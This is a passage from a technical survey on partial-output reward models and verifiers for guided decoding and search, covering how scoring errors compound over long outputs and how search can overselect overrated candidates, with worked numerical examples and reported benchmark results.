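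The same idea works for tasks other than written solutions. *OASES* (2026) applies it to a language model that searches for information over several turns. Before and after each search, the method estimates how well the question can be answered, and it uses the improvement as the reward for that search. A search that returns true but irrelevant facts therefore receives a reward close to zero. The final answer receives a separate reward.

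### Token rewards that add up to the full score

Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, start from ordinary preference pairs but change the form of the reward. Their reward model is itself a language model, π_r, and the score of an answer is the logarithm of its probability:

r(x, y) = log π_r(y₁ | x) + log π_r(y₂ | x, y₁) + …

Training multiplies these sums by a constant and applies the Bradley-Terry loss to them. Because the probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to 1, the scores of all finished answers together determine the reward of every token, so the proof that prefix scores can be arbitrary no longer applies. However, a real dataset covers only a tiny share of the possible answers.

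In principle, the restriction doesn't limit which preferences the reward model can represent. Xu and colleagues take any reward r and subtract log Σ exp(r), where the sum runs over all answers to the prompt. The result is the logarithm of a probability. Preferences between answers don't change, because the same amount is subtracted from the reward of every answer to the prompt.

During decoding, the program multiplies the base model's probability for each next token by π_r(token)^(1/β), then rescales the results so they sum to 1. Scoring every candidate token takes one call to each model. But this token-by-token rule doesn't sample exactly from the target distribution, as an example with β = 1 shows. The base model is equally likely to begin with A or B.

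| Prefix | Ending | exp(r) | Base model's probability of this ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | excellent | 9 | 1% |
| A | poor | 1 | 99% |
| B | good | 5 | 50% |
| B | also good | 5 | 50% |

The values of exp(r) add up to 10 for each prefix, so π_r gives A and B the same probability and the program begins with A half the time. In the target distribution, only 18% of outputs begin with A. The token reward gives full weight to A's excellent ending, although the base model almost never produces it.

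The method still did well on dialogue. On 300 HH-RLHF prompts, GPT-4 preferred GenARM's answer to ARGS's 65% of the time and ARGS's answer 26% of the time. Against DPO, which fine-tunes the language model itself on preference pairs, GenARM won 48% and lost 45%. GenARM took 7 seconds to generate 128 tokens, while cascade reward sampling took 87. There is less evidence that GenARM rewards the right tokens. Xu and colleagues give one example, in which "respect" and "kind" get high rewards and "ignore" and "cruel" get low ones. They leave mathematics and code to future work.

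### Labels for each step

The most direct way to train a backward-looking score is to have people mark each step as correct, neutral or incorrect. The reward model then learns to predict each step's mark at the end of that step, using a cross-entropy loss that treats the steps as separate classification problems. In PRM800K, the best-known dataset of this kind, annotators stopped at the first error, so the data contain no labels for reasoning after a mistake, including reasoning that repairs it. Gan and colleagues consider this gap important.

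Gan and colleagues also tested how well such labels guide a search. A small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, wrote solutions to MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, while a 4-billion-parameter reward model chose which partial solutions to keep. The search kept four at a time and extended each in eight ways. It solved 59.8% of the problems with a reward model trained on human step labels, and 75.2% with one trained on labels that copied the final outcome to every step. In another of the paper's experiments, single unguided attempts by Qwen3-1.7B succeeded 65.8% of the time, so the search guided by human labels apparently did worse than no search.

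This fits the idea that search needs a forecast, but the comparison isn't clean, because the step labels came from only a fifth of PRM800K and the outcome labels came from a different dataset. The paper's ablations, which use its own architecture, suggest that step labels are better for finding mistakes and outcome labels are better for guiding search. On ProcessBench, a test of finding mistakes in solutions, step labels alone scored 58.3% and outcome labels alone scored 56.2%. In beam search, averaged over two sets of problems, step labels scored 59.7% and outcome labels scored 69.5%.

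A language model can replace the human annotators. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) turns a judge model's probabilities into a training objective for the reward model, without step labels or correct answers. This costs little, but the reward model will presumably learn to miss the errors that the judge misses.

Another option is to prompt the judge for a forward-looking score instead of training it. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), a judge with access to a grading rubric rated each partial response from 0 to 100 for its potential to become a good complete one. Beam search with these ratings improved with a larger budget in every setting, and in most settings it beat generating a single answer directly. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B on a set of science questions, where the search did worse, particularly at small budgets.

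### The best ending or the average ending?

Regression and rollouts usually estimate the average value of the base model's completions, which Rashid and colleagues (2025) argue is the wrong target. In their example, the base model completes prefix A with a response worth 6 or one worth −6, equally often, and always completes prefix B with a response worth 4. B has the higher average (4 versus 0), but the best response begins with A. They conclude that a prefix's value shouldn't depend on the base model, since guided decoding is meant to improve on that model.

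The conclusion is too strong because A is better only for a program that can avoid the response worth −6. In this example, the weight W favours B when β is above about 3 and A when β is lower.

To train a best-ending score, Rashid and colleagues require that

V(prefix) = highest V(prefix + token) over all possible next tokens

Training alternates between the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on finished pairs and half the squared difference between the two sides of this equation. To find the maximum, a normal reward model would need a separate call for each of the tens of thousands of tokens in the vocabulary. The new model, FaRMA, has a larger output layer, so a single call on the text so far scores every possible next token. This also speeds up decoding. A Reddit summary took 53 calls to the reward model, compared with 584 for PARGS, and 100 summaries took 5 minutes instead of 31.

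They prove that, in the limit of unlimited data, no prefix can score higher than a prefix of the best answer. But if "best ending" is taken literally, nearly every prefix has an excellent one, because a writer can follow any opening with "Let me start again" and a perfect answer. Exact best-ending scores would then satisfy the theorem but be almost equal, so they would give hardly any guidance. Taking a maximum over the whole vocabulary is also risky when the scores contain errors. If the errors were independent and normally distributed, the largest of 50,000 would make a score about four standard deviations too high. Most of those tokens never follow that prefix in the training data, so little would correct the overestimate.

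FaRMA averaged a reward of 2.05 on 100 summaries, compared with 1.56 for PARGS and 1.15 for controlled decoding, with standard errors below 0.2. On 50 dialogues, its lead over PARGS was too small to distinguish from noise. Because the architecture and the target changed together, the results can't show which target is better. For a wide search, the best target is probably the best ending the search has a realistic chance of finding, which no simple loss measures directly.

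### Joining step labels and final outcomes

Recent work tries to combine the detail of step labels with the large supply of outcome labels. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, propose conditional reward modelling. For each step t, the model estimates h(t), the probability that the solution goes wrong at this step if it hasn't done so before. The score of a prefix is the probability that nothing has gone wrong yet:

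S(t) = (1 − h(1)) · (1 − h(2)) · … · (1 − h(t))

If h is 0.05, 0.05 and 0.4 for three steps, the score S falls from 0.95 to 0.90 and then to 0.54. If the solution's answer is right, the loss is −log S at the last step. If the answer is wrong, the loss is −log(1 − S) at the last step plus a term that rewards the model for identifying the step with the first error.

The final outcome thus affects the training of every step. But S(t) still mainly scores the steps already taken. Zhang and colleagues describe its logarithm as measuring the chance of reaching a correct answer, although that chance also depends on the steps still to come. A true but useless step has an h near 0 and leaves the score unchanged.

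Beam search with 100 samples and Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 64.1% of MATH500 when it used conditional reward modelling, compared with 60.1% with an ordinary process reward model and 60.7% with an outcome reward model. On Gaokao2023, a set of problems from the Chinese university entrance exam, the figures were 48.4%, 43.8% and 43.7%. With Llama 3.1 8B, conditional reward modelling roughly matched the best alternative on MATH500.

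The method depends heavily on labels that mark where the first error occurred. Zhang and colleagues varied the share of these labels in a best-of-128 test. Their model chose a correct solution 38.2% of the time without the labels, 47.6% with a tenth of them, and 56.6% with all of them. Majority voting on the final answer was right 44.8% of the time.

Gan and colleagues object that a mistake needn't be permanent. S(t) can never rise, but a language model can notice an error and correct it. Their alternative, reasoning state propagation, estimates two probabilities at each step. The break probability is the chance that the step introduces an error into valid reasoning, and the repair probability is the chance that it fixes an earlier one. If G is the probability that the reasoning currently contains no unresolved error, then

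new G = old G · (1 − break) + (1 − old G) · repair

Suppose a probable mistake has lowered G to 0.1, and the next step begins "Wait, 7 leaves remainder 2." With a repair probability of 0.8 and a break probability of 0.05, G rises to 0.82. Under conditional reward modelling, G could only stay at 0.1 or fall.

Human labels train G at each labelled step, and outcome labels train its final value. Because the final value depends on every earlier update, an outcome label also adjusts the break and repair probabilities along the way. The default mix has three outcome-labelled solutions for each step-labelled one. In the search described above, with four partial solutions and eight extensions of each, the results were:

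| Training of the 4B reward model | MATH500 | Gaokao |
|---|---|---|
| Human step labels only | 59.8% | 53.3% |
| Conditional reward modelling with added outcome labels | 68.2% | 55.3% |
| Final outcome copied to every step | 75.2% | 64.8% |
| Human step labels, with the outcome label at the last step | 75.4% | 63.2% |
| Reasoning state propagation | 78.6% | 65.8% |

Reasoning state propagation came first at all three search widths that Gan and colleagues tried with this reward model, but its lead is modest given a standard error of nearly 2 points on 500 problems. Copying the outcome to every step, the simplest method that uses outcome labels, performed nearly as well.

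The ablations suggest that the influence of outcome labels on earlier steps matters most. Average accuracy on the two sets fell from 72.2% to 68.9% with repair switched off, and fell further, to 65.5%, when that influence was removed.

Conditional reward modelling performed best in the paper by Zhang and colleagues that introduced it, but fell well behind other methods in the paper by Gan and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues trained it on labels from rollouts, whereas Gan and colleagues used human labels and a newer base model. If newer models correct themselves more often, the method's assumption that the first error is final would also hurt its performance more.

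### An ordinary language model as the scorer

A language model learns to predict the next token after every prefix in its training text, so unfinished text isn't unfamiliar input. Chegini and Feizi (2026), in *Off-the-Shelf LLMs as Process Scorers*, use this to score partial solutions without training a reward model. A small model samples up to 32 candidate chunks of fixed length, typically 20 or 50 tokens. A large model then computes how probable it finds each one:

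score = large model's average log-probability per token − small model's average log-probability per token

The program keeps the highest-scoring chunk and continues from there. The large model helps score the chunks but does not generate any text. Subtracting the small model's figure favours text that the large model rates as more plausible than the small one does.

Chegini and Feizi compared this with search guided by Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a trained process reward model with 72 billion parameters. They chose chunk lengths that kept the number of scoring rounds similar. With 32 candidates per round, the accuracies were:

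| Small model and large scorer | Problems | Language model as scorer | Trained 72B reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B and 32B | GSM8K (school mathematics) | 92.5% | 92.3% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B and 32B | MATH | 69.6% | 69.8% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B and 32B | Minerva Math | 39.0% | 32.4% |
| Llama 1B and 70B | GSM8K (school mathematics) | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| Llama 1B and 70B | MATH | 46.2% | 46.8% |
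| Llama 1B and 70B | Minerva Math | 21.7% | 12.5% |

Comparing chunks of equal length is essential because it removes a bias toward longer steps. When Chegini and Feizi scored natural reasoning steps, the large model gave longer steps a higher average probability per token, perhaps because the opening words of a step are the hardest to predict. A chunk can also stop in the middle of a sentence, because a language model can score an incomplete sentence.

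The score measures how much the text resembles what the large model would write, not its correctness or probability of success. It seems to be good for guiding generation locally but poor for judging finished solutions. When Chegini and Feizi used the large model's likelihood to choose among finished solutions to MATH problems, accuracy fell from 55.8% to 52.6% as the number of candidates grew. The method also requires a much stronger model, which could answer the question itself. With a 7B model guided by a 72B one, average accuracy came within 0.4 points of the 72B model's greedy answers, so the reason to use the method is to save compute.

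### When the base model or the subject changes

Forward-looking scores depend on the model that writes the endings. A short, clever approach may succeed 20% of the time with a weak model and 90% with a strong one, while a long routine calculation succeeds 50% and 80% of the time. A perfect value function for the weak model would then prefer the calculation, which is the worse opening for the strong model. Rashid and colleagues point out that controlled decoding needs new rollouts and a retrained value function for every new base model.

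Scores learned from preference pairs are easier to reuse. Xu and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter GenARM reward model to guide a 70-billion-parameter base model. This recovered more than 70% of the improvement from training the large model directly with DPO. However, the reward model was built on a base model from the same family, which may have made the transfer easier.

By definition, backward-looking labels don't depend on the base model, but a reward model trained on them is still trained on a particular style of writing. Gan and colleagues tested this by using reward models to choose among finished MATH500 solutions from six models, averaging the results for 8 to 128 candidates. On solutions from Llama 3 70B, a reward model trained on human step labels raised accuracy from 43.6% for a single attempt to 57.2%. On solutions from a Qwen3 model trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1,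 the same reward model lowered accuracy from 51.6% to 46.0%. A reward model trained with each solution's outcome copied to every step reached 62.4% on those Qwen3 solutions. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, trained on many more step labels, reached 61.0%, so the failure isn't inherent in step labels.

A change of subject may be harder to handle than a change of model. Most experiments with step scores use mathematics, where labels can come from automatically checking the final answer. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), a survey, reports a finding that step-level reward models judge the logical coherence of mathematical language better than the nuances of natural-language descriptions. Zhang and colleagues retrained their model on labelled reasoning from several other subjects. In best-of-64 selection, it beat an ordinary process reward model by 6 points in physics and by about 3 in biology and history.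 This suggests that the training method works in other subjects when step labels exist for them, but the experiment doesn't test whether a model trained on mathematics could score reasoning about history.

Good step rewards can be hard to find even in formal reasoning. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) describes attempts to reward intermediate steps during reinforcement learning. The rewards came from a language-model judge, rules that checked intermediate values, and measures of the model's uncertainty. None gave a useful learning signal for any of three model sizes on either of two datasets. Signals that did seem plausible differed substantially between linear algebra and logical inference.

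## How do small scoring errors grow over a long output?

Training can reduce a reward model's errors on prefixes but can't remove them. A program that uses the model to guide every token therefore relies on hundreds of imperfect scores for one output. The combined effect depends less on the size of each error than on how the errors at neighbouring prefixes are related. Rohatgi and colleagues give two examples small enough to solve by hand.

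### A ten per cent error, repeated

In the first example, a base model writes H letters and picks a, b or c with equal probability each time. An output gets a reward of 1 if it contains no c and 0 otherwise. The target distribution weights outputs by this reward, so it gives every string of a's and b's the same probability. The exact value of a prefix is the probability that the full output contains no c when the base model finishes it. After h letters, this is (2/3)^(H−h) if the prefix contains no c and 0 otherwise.

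Now suppose a learned score is exact except that it overrates every prefix ending in a by a factor of 1 + ε. To choose the next letter, the program multiplies the base model's probability of 1/3 by the score of the extended prefix. After cancelling the common factors, the weights are 1 + ε for a, 1 for b and 0 for c, so

probability of a = (1 + ε) / (2 + ε)

where the target has 1/2. For ε = 0.1 this is 0.524. Every output still earns the full reward, because c never appears, and in a short output nobody would notice the bias. But the expected surplus of a's grows in proportion to H, while the random variation in their number grows only with √H.

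| Letters (H) | Expected surplus of a's | Standard deviation in the target | Surplus in standard deviations | Distance from the target | How much rarer a balanced output becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.4 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 1.1 times |
| 1,000 | 24 | 16 | 1.5 | 0.55 | 3.1 times |
| 10,000 | 238 | 50 | 4.8 | 0.98 | 85,000 times |

The distance in the table is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. At 10,000 letters, for example, an output has more than 5,119 a's about 1% of the time under the target and 99% under guidance. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the distance is at least of order ε√H until it approaches its maximum of 1, so even a small error will eventually bring it near that maximum if the error doesn't shrink as outputs get longer.

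Scoring errors don't average out, even when their directions are random. Suppose the score overrates a after some prefixes and b after others, in any pattern. The overall surplus of a's may disappear, but the program still writes the overrated letter too often, and this surplus is exactly as large as the surplus of a's was before. The distance from the target is also the same. The damage is only harder to see, and it matters less to someone who cares only about the overall share of a's.

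Things can't get much worse than in this example if every score is within a factor of 1 + ε of the truth. Rohatgi and colleagues' own upper bound on the distance is H·√(2 log(1 + ε)), which grows linearly with H. At ε = 0.1 it passes 1 after three letters and so rules nothing out. A tighter calculation is possible. At each letter, the KL divergence of the guided choice from the target's choice is at most (log(1 + ε))²/2, by a standard inequality called Hoeffding's lemma. These divergences add up along the output, and Pinsker's inequality limits the distance to the square root of half their sum:

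distance ≤ ½ · log(1 + ε) · √H

For small errors of this kind, the true growth rate is therefore √H. The formula guarantees a distance below 0.1 if the scores are accurate to within 2% for 100 decisions, or 0.6% for 1,000.

H is the number of decisions, so a program that scores 1,600 tokens in blocks of 16 has an H of 100 rather than 1,600. The smaller H helps as long as block scores are at least as accurate as token scores. This may partly explain why 30-token blocks did better than single tokens in Xie and colleagues' experiments.

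Rohatgi and colleagues also trained small networks to score prefixes in the letter task, using regression on rollouts, so the errors came from training rather than being added by hand. They compared the token-by-token sampler with one that sometimes backtracks by erasing letters it has written. The token-by-token sampler was further from the target, and the gap widened as H grew. Both samplers used the true reward for the last letter, so neither produced an output containing c, and the errors affected only how often each allowed output appeared.

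### Scores that arrive one step late

In the second example, the base model writes H binary digits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the reward is the share of 1s. With β = 1/H, the factor exp(r/β) is e raised to the number of 1s. In the target distribution each digit is then 1 with probability e/(1 + e), or 0.73, so the mean reward is also 0.73. The exact weight after h digits is

W = e^(number of 1s so far) · ((1 + e)/2)^(H−h)

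Suppose the learned score gives each prefix the exact W of that prefix without its last digit. When the program compares 0 and 1 as the next digit, both get the same score, so the score has no effect. The program then samples exactly as the base model would, and the mean reward is 0.5. This happens even though no score is off by more than a factor of 1.86 at any length. The training objective that defines the target distribution (reward minus β times the KL divergence) falls from 0.62 to 0.50.

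The late score would look excellent by the usual measures. For 100-digit outputs from the base model, the correlation between the logarithm of the score after 75 digits and the final reward is 0.86 for the late score and 0.87 for the exact one. The late score contains nearly all the information about the prefix but none about the digit that the program has to choose. The high correlations that Quamar and colleagues measured between partial and final scores therefore can't rule out this kind of failure.

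Real scores could lag in a similar way when a mistake only becomes visible later. For example, a wrong intermediate result may look plausible until the next line of the calculation uses it. Rohatgi and colleagues built a task with this property, in which the value of the prefix at many positions depends on whether a certain count is odd or even. This is known to be hard for neural networks to learn, but at other positions the text gives the answer. The token-by-token sampler took longer than the backtracking one to find a correct output, and the gap widened as H grew. A late score can still show that the previous choice was bad, but only a program that can go back and change that choice can use this information.

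### When intermediate errors cancel

The intermediate factors that cancel with exact values also cancel with any consistent value function, in which the score V of each prefix equals the base model's average of the scores one token later. Call that average N:

N(prefix) = Σ p(t | prefix) · V(prefix + t), summed over all next tokens t

At each step the program picks token t with probability p(t | prefix) · V(prefix + t) / N(prefix). Multiplying these probabilities along a whole output y gives

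p(y) · V(y) / N(empty prefix) · [ product of V(prefix) / N(prefix) over all the prefixes in between ]

If V is consistent, every factor in the square brackets is 1, and only the score of the finished output matters. If it isn't, each decision contributes a factor slightly above or below 1. In the letter example with ε = 0.1, that factor is 1.048 after an a and 0.952 after a b, and the product for a long output contains thousands of these factors.

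The letter example is easy to repair in this sense. The repair leaves the scores of finished outputs 10% too high for those ending in a, and replaces every earlier score with the base model's average of the scores one letter later. All prefixes of the same length without a c then have the same score, so the program writes a and b equally often until the last letter, which is biased toward a. The distance from the target is 0.024 for outputs of any length, whereas before the repair it was 0.98 at 10,000 letters.

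Rohatgi and colleagues prove the general version. If a consistent value function is within a factor of 1 + ε of the truth, the distance is at most √(2 log(1 + ε)), however long the output is. (The tighter calculation above, applied to a single decision, gives half of log(1 + ε), which is about 0.05 for ε = 0.1.)

Regression on rollouts does not ensure that the learned scores are consistent. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, they would be exact and therefore consistent. In practice, a network's error on "The journey takes" will differ from its average error on the prefixes that extend it by one word, and the regression loss does not penalise this difference. Temporal-difference learning does penalise it, which reduces the difference but does not eliminate it.

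Consistency can be built in by learning a second language model, π̃, and defining the scores through it:

V(prefix + t) = V(prefix) · π̃(t | prefix) / p(t | prefix)

The last ratio averages 1 under the base model, because the probabilities of π̃ add up to 1. Earlier experiments had found such implicit scores more effective for token-level guidance than separately learned ones, and Rohatgi and colleagues offer the cancellation as an explanation. The cancellation doesn't apply to GenARM's token rewards, because the factor by which the program multiplies p generally doesn't average 1 under the base model.

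A sampler can be consistent and still be inaccurate. The biased sampler from the letter example, which writes the letter a 52.4% of the time, has a consistent value function, because the sampler itself can be taken as π̃. The error is then in the scores of finished outputs, and the score for a string of 100 a's is too high by a factor of about 105. So the guarantee is only as good as the final scores, and small errors in π̃ at every token can compound into a large error over a whole output.

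### Counting failed steps

For reasoning problems there is a cruder model, in which each step is simply right or wrong. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Guided Verifier*, use it to analyse a system for problems that combine text and images. One model writes the solution, and a second one, the verifier, comments on each step before the next begins. Let ε now be the probability that a step goes wrong when all earlier steps were right, and let T be the number of steps. Without a verifier, the probability of a solution with no wrong step is

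(1 − ε)^T

If the verifier misses a fraction δ of the errors and the rest get repaired, it is

(1 − εδ)^T

With ε = 0.05, δ = 0.2 and T = 50, the verifier raises the probability of success from 8% to 61%. This value of ε is plausible, since about 5% of the labelled steps in Sun and colleagues' training data were wrong. The probability of success still declines exponentially with the number of steps, only five times more slowly than without the verifier, although Sun and colleagues describe the effect as an exponential suppression of errors. At 250 steps, the probability with the verifier is down to 8%.

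The formula also rests on several assumptions, and small departures from them change the result a lot:

| Case | Solutions with no wrong step after 50 steps |
|---|---|
| No verifier | 8% |
| Verifier as in the formula | 61% |
| Only three quarters of the attempted repairs succeed | 36% |
| All repairs succeed, but the verifier objects to 10% of correct steps and a fifth of those get worse | 23% |

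False alarms do so much damage because correct steps outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1.

The formula allows the solver and the verifier to fail on the same steps, since δ is the share of errors that the verifier misses, but it treats the steps as independent trials with the same error rate. Real problems vary in difficulty. If the error rate is 1% on half of the problems and 9% on the other half, the average is still 5%. Without a verifier, however, 31% of solutions get through 50 steps, nearly all of them on the easier problems. With the verifier, 65% do. A decline calculated from an average error rate can therefore be far too steep.

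Whether the solver can repair a wrong step also matters, because the formula counts only solutions in which every step is valid. Under Gan and colleagues' break and repair probabilities, if a solver breaks valid reasoning 5% of the time and repairs faulty reasoning 20% of the time, the share of its solutions with no unresolved error settles at 0.20/(0.20 + 0.05), or 80%, and stays there however long the solutions become.

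Sun and colleagues' results suggest that verifiers in practice fall far short of the ideal case. When ε is small, the formula implies that success with a verifier is roughly the success rate without one, raised to the power δ. On MathVerse, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams, their 8-billion-parameter solver was right 46.8% of the time alone. According to the formula, a verifier that missed a fifth of the errors should have raised this to 86%. The trained verifier raised it to 47.2%, and an untrained one lowered it to 45.7%. Fitting the formula to the trained verifier's gains on this and three other sets of problems gives values of δ between 0.82 and 0.99. These values combine missed errors, failed repairs, new mistakes and problems that the solver couldn't do anyway, so they don't show what share of errors the verifier missed. Accuracy on MathVerse did reach 51.1% after reinforcement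 learning trained the solver to work with the verifier, compared with 47.8% after reinforcement learning alone.

Soh and Lim (2026), in *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models*, derive the same decline for robots. If no step makes progress with a probability above γ, a plan of T steps succeeds with a probability of at most γ^T. They also analyse a verifier that judges complete plans and sometimes rejects valid ones or accepts invalid ones. Each new attempt gives the robot another chance to find a valid plan, but also to accept an invalid one. Suppose the verifier accepts 95% of valid plans and 5% of invalid ones, and each step fails 5% of the time. The first plan it accepts is valid 61% of the time for plans of 50 steps, but only 10% of the time for plans of 100 steps, because valid plans are much rarer among the longer candidates while the verifier's error rates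 stay the same.

### The parallel with imitation learning

In imitation learning, a program learns to copy an expert's actions from recordings. Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026), in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, credit Ross and Bagnell's 2010 work on imitation learning with the observation that, at a fixed error rate per step, the success rate falls as the number of steps grows. The step-failure formula is the simplest version of this effect.

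Imitation learning adds a second mechanism. The recordings contain only situations that the expert got into, so after one mistake the program may face a situation it wasn't trained on, where it is likely to make more mistakes. If the error rate is 1% per step and, in the worst case, every step after the first mistake is also wrong, the expected number of wrong steps is 0.53 in a run of 10 steps and 1.97 in a run of 20, so doubling the length almost quadruples the number. If mistakes didn't lead to further ones, the number would only double, from 0.1 to 0.2.

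The letter example has no such effect because the score is equally wrong after every prefix the program can reach, so its errors compound only through multiplication. In practice, both mechanisms can affect guided decoding. If a reward model was trained on the base model's outputs, successful guidance leads the program to prefixes that the base model rarely writes, where the reward model has had the least training. The error rate ε may then rise along the output, in which case formulas that hold it constant will underestimate the accumulated error.

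### Error measures that guarantee too little

The bounds above assume that every score is within a factor of 1 + ε of its true value. Nobody can check this for a real reward model, so developers report average errors. Rohatgi and colleagues construct cases in which the scores are useless even though three natural averages or limits on the error are tiny.

The first measure is the average ratio between learned and exact scores, taken over the base model's own prefixes. Suppose the base model writes 40 random binary digits, and outputs that don't begin with 20 zeros have zero weight. About a million outputs do begin with 20 zeros. One of these, the secret output, has a weight slightly above 1 and makes up half of the target distribution. The others each have a weight of about one millionth. A learned score that is exact for the first 20 digits and then ignores the secret output has an average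 error below one in a million, because the base model almost never gets near that output. But the scores give no information about the secret output's last 20 digits, so a program that relies on them may have only a one in a million chance of writing it.

Limiting the absolute error of every score is not enough either. Suppose a single string of 40 digits earns 1 and all others earn 0. The exact value of any prefix of up to 20 digits is then at most about one millionth. Scoring all of these prefixes 0 gives a tiny absolute error, but the program gets no guidance until it has guessed 20 digits correctly. The sampler compares candidates by the ratio of their scores, so small values need to be accurate in relative terms. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that a good guarantee is still possible if the absolute errors are small compared with the value of the empty prefix, and if the program knows that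 value and adds a small multiple of it to every score.

The third measure is the mean squared error of β log V. Even when this error is small over both the base model's prefixes and the target's, the program's outputs can be far from the target distribution. In one counterexample, the base model hardly ever begins with 0, while the target does so half the time and then almost always continues with one secret string. The learned score rates every continuation after the 0 as highly as the secret one. As a result, at least a quarter of the target's probability lies on outputs that the program writes too rarely by a factor of more than 2^(H−3). Both averages stay small because the base model rarely begins with 0 and the target rarely departs from the secret string.

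During training, developers usually watch the squared error on rollouts from the base model. This loss has the weaknesses of both of the first two measures, because it is an absolute error and it averages over the base model's outputs. A perfect ranking of the candidates doesn't guarantee the right distribution either. In the example with binary digits, squaring every exact weight would keep the candidates in the same order, but the program would write 1 with a probability of 88% instead of 73%.

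Rohatgi and colleagues do find a condition on average error that is strong enough to support a guarantee for their backtracking sampler. At every length, the ratio of learned to exact score and its inverse must each average at most 1 + ε over prefixes from the target distribution. The guarantee can't extend to the token-by-token sampler, because that sampler still goes wrong in the letter example, which meets the condition. The condition is also hard to test, since a test would need exact scores for prefixes drawn from the target distribution, which guided decoding is still trying to reach.

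## What happens when search or training optimises partial scores?

The ε√H growth of error applies to a program that samples in proportion to its scores. Most search programs instead keep only the highest-scoring candidates, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring text more likely with every update. Both are therefore more likely to select text that the reward model overrates.

### The highest score is usually too high

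If N candidate steps are equally good and the reward model's errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the highest score is on average about 1.03σ too high for N = 4 and 1.77σ too high for N = 16. A program that picks the highest-scoring of 16 candidates at each of ten steps and adds up their scores overestimates the total by about 18σ on average.

The overestimate does no harm in this case, since every candidate is equally good. When candidates differ, part of the winner's lead is real. If true quality is also normally distributed, with standard deviation s, the real fraction of the lead is s²/(s² + σ²). With s = σ, the winner among 16 looks 2.5σ better than average but is only 1.25σ better. The shrinking variance of scores in Quamar and colleagues' experiments suggests that candidates often become more alike later in an output. If s falls to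 half of σ, the winner still looks 2σ better than average but is only 0.4σ better.

With errors of this kind, more candidates always help, though quality improves by less than the scores do. Search can do harm when some errors are large and systematic. Suppose one candidate in 100 contains a mistake that the reward model scores above everything else. A program that takes one random candidate at each of ten steps has about a 10% chance of including such a mistake. If it takes the highest-scoring of 16 candidates at each step, the chance is about 80%.

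Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, try to calculate how many candidates are too many. In their model, one of n candidates is correct and has a true quality Δ higher than the others. The best-scoring wrong candidate gets a bonus of about σ√(2 log(n − 1)) from being the luckiest of many. The bonus exceeds Δ when n is larger than

1 + exp( Δ² / (2σ²) )

This limit is 2.6 candidates for Δ = σ, 8.4 for Δ = 2σ and 91 for Δ = 3σ.

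The formula is very pessimistic because it assumes that only one candidate is correct, however large the pool. Even then, going past the limit doesn't make search worse than chance. With Δ = σ and 16 candidates, the correct one gets the top score 26% of the time, compared with 6% for a random pick. If a fixed share of the candidates is correct, a larger pool makes the top-scoring candidate more likely to be correct. Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption is the hardest case and that wider search may still help beyond the limit.

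The experiments compare two scorers on MR-BEN, a set of 5,975 questions from ten subjects. One is perplexity, which measures how hard the text is for the language model itself to predict, so lower is better. The other is a 7-billion-parameter process reward model trained on Math-Shepherd. A beam search of width k keeps k partial solutions and extends each in k ways, so a width of 4 gives 16 candidates per step.

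| Language model | Perplexity, width 1 | Perplexity, width 4 | Process reward model, width 1 | Process reward model, width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.3% | 71.4% | 71.7% | 75.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.7% | 54.3% | 59.2% | 65.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 42.4% | 38.5% | 42.3% | 51.2% |

The standard errors are as large as 3.7 points, so the individual changes are uncertain, but the process reward model helped all three language models. If the losses with perplexity are real, independent errors can't explain them, so the scorer must tend to give wrong steps better scores, perhaps because bland or repetitive text is easy to predict.

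Dalal and colleagues suggest checking the gap between the two highest scores, which can be done without knowing the correct answers. When perplexity was used to guide Mistral on biology questions, the gap was below 0.1 in 44% of selections. In one case, the correct solution was eliminated by a margin of 0.009. A small gap can also mean that both candidates are good, so it is only a warning sign.

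### Passing a faulty step or rejecting a sound one

In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) call it a soundness error when a verifier accepts an incorrect step, and a completeness error when it rejects a correct one. They argue that soundness errors often do more harm, because the program builds on an incorrect step it has accepted, but can ask the language model for another step after rejecting a correct one.

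A small calculation shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a language model writes a correct next step half the time, and the program keeps asking until the verifier accepts one:

| Wrong steps accepted | Correct steps rejected | Ten accepted steps all correct | Attempts per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 35% | 2.0 |
| 10% | 0% | 39% | 1.8 |
| 1% | 10% | 90% | 2.2 |
| 1% | 50% | 82% | 3.9 |

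Removing all of the first verifier's completeness errors (rejecting correct steps) barely helps, while cutting its soundness errors (accepting wrong steps) to a tenth makes a fully correct solution more than twice as likely. Even a verifier that rejects half of all correct steps does well if it rarely accepts a wrong one, but the program then needs almost four attempts per step.

The calculation assumes that each new attempt is independent. If the verifier always rejects the same unusual but correct argument, retrying won't help. Beam search doesn't retry, so it fails if the verifier rejects every sound prefix in the pool, just as it does if the verifier accepts only faulty ones.

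Balcan and colleagues analyse a verifier that learns from corrections while working with a language model. It is allowed a limited number of soundness errors and is designed to make as few other mistakes as possible. In some of their examples, allowing one more soundness error eliminates an arbitrarily large number of completeness errors, so requiring perfect soundness can lead to many more mistakes. They also prove that a verifier can make a weak language model much more reliable, provided the model has at least a small chance of writing a correct next step. The rate of wrong solutions then depends on the verifier's soundness errors.

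But completeness errors can do harm in their theory. In one constructed case, rejecting a correct step leads the language model to write different text, with a hidden mistake that almost never appeared in the verifier's training data. A verifier that learned only from recorded interactions with an expert verifier would miss the mistake, but one that learned from the consequences of its own decisions could avoid it.

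### When repeated sampling overtakes guided search

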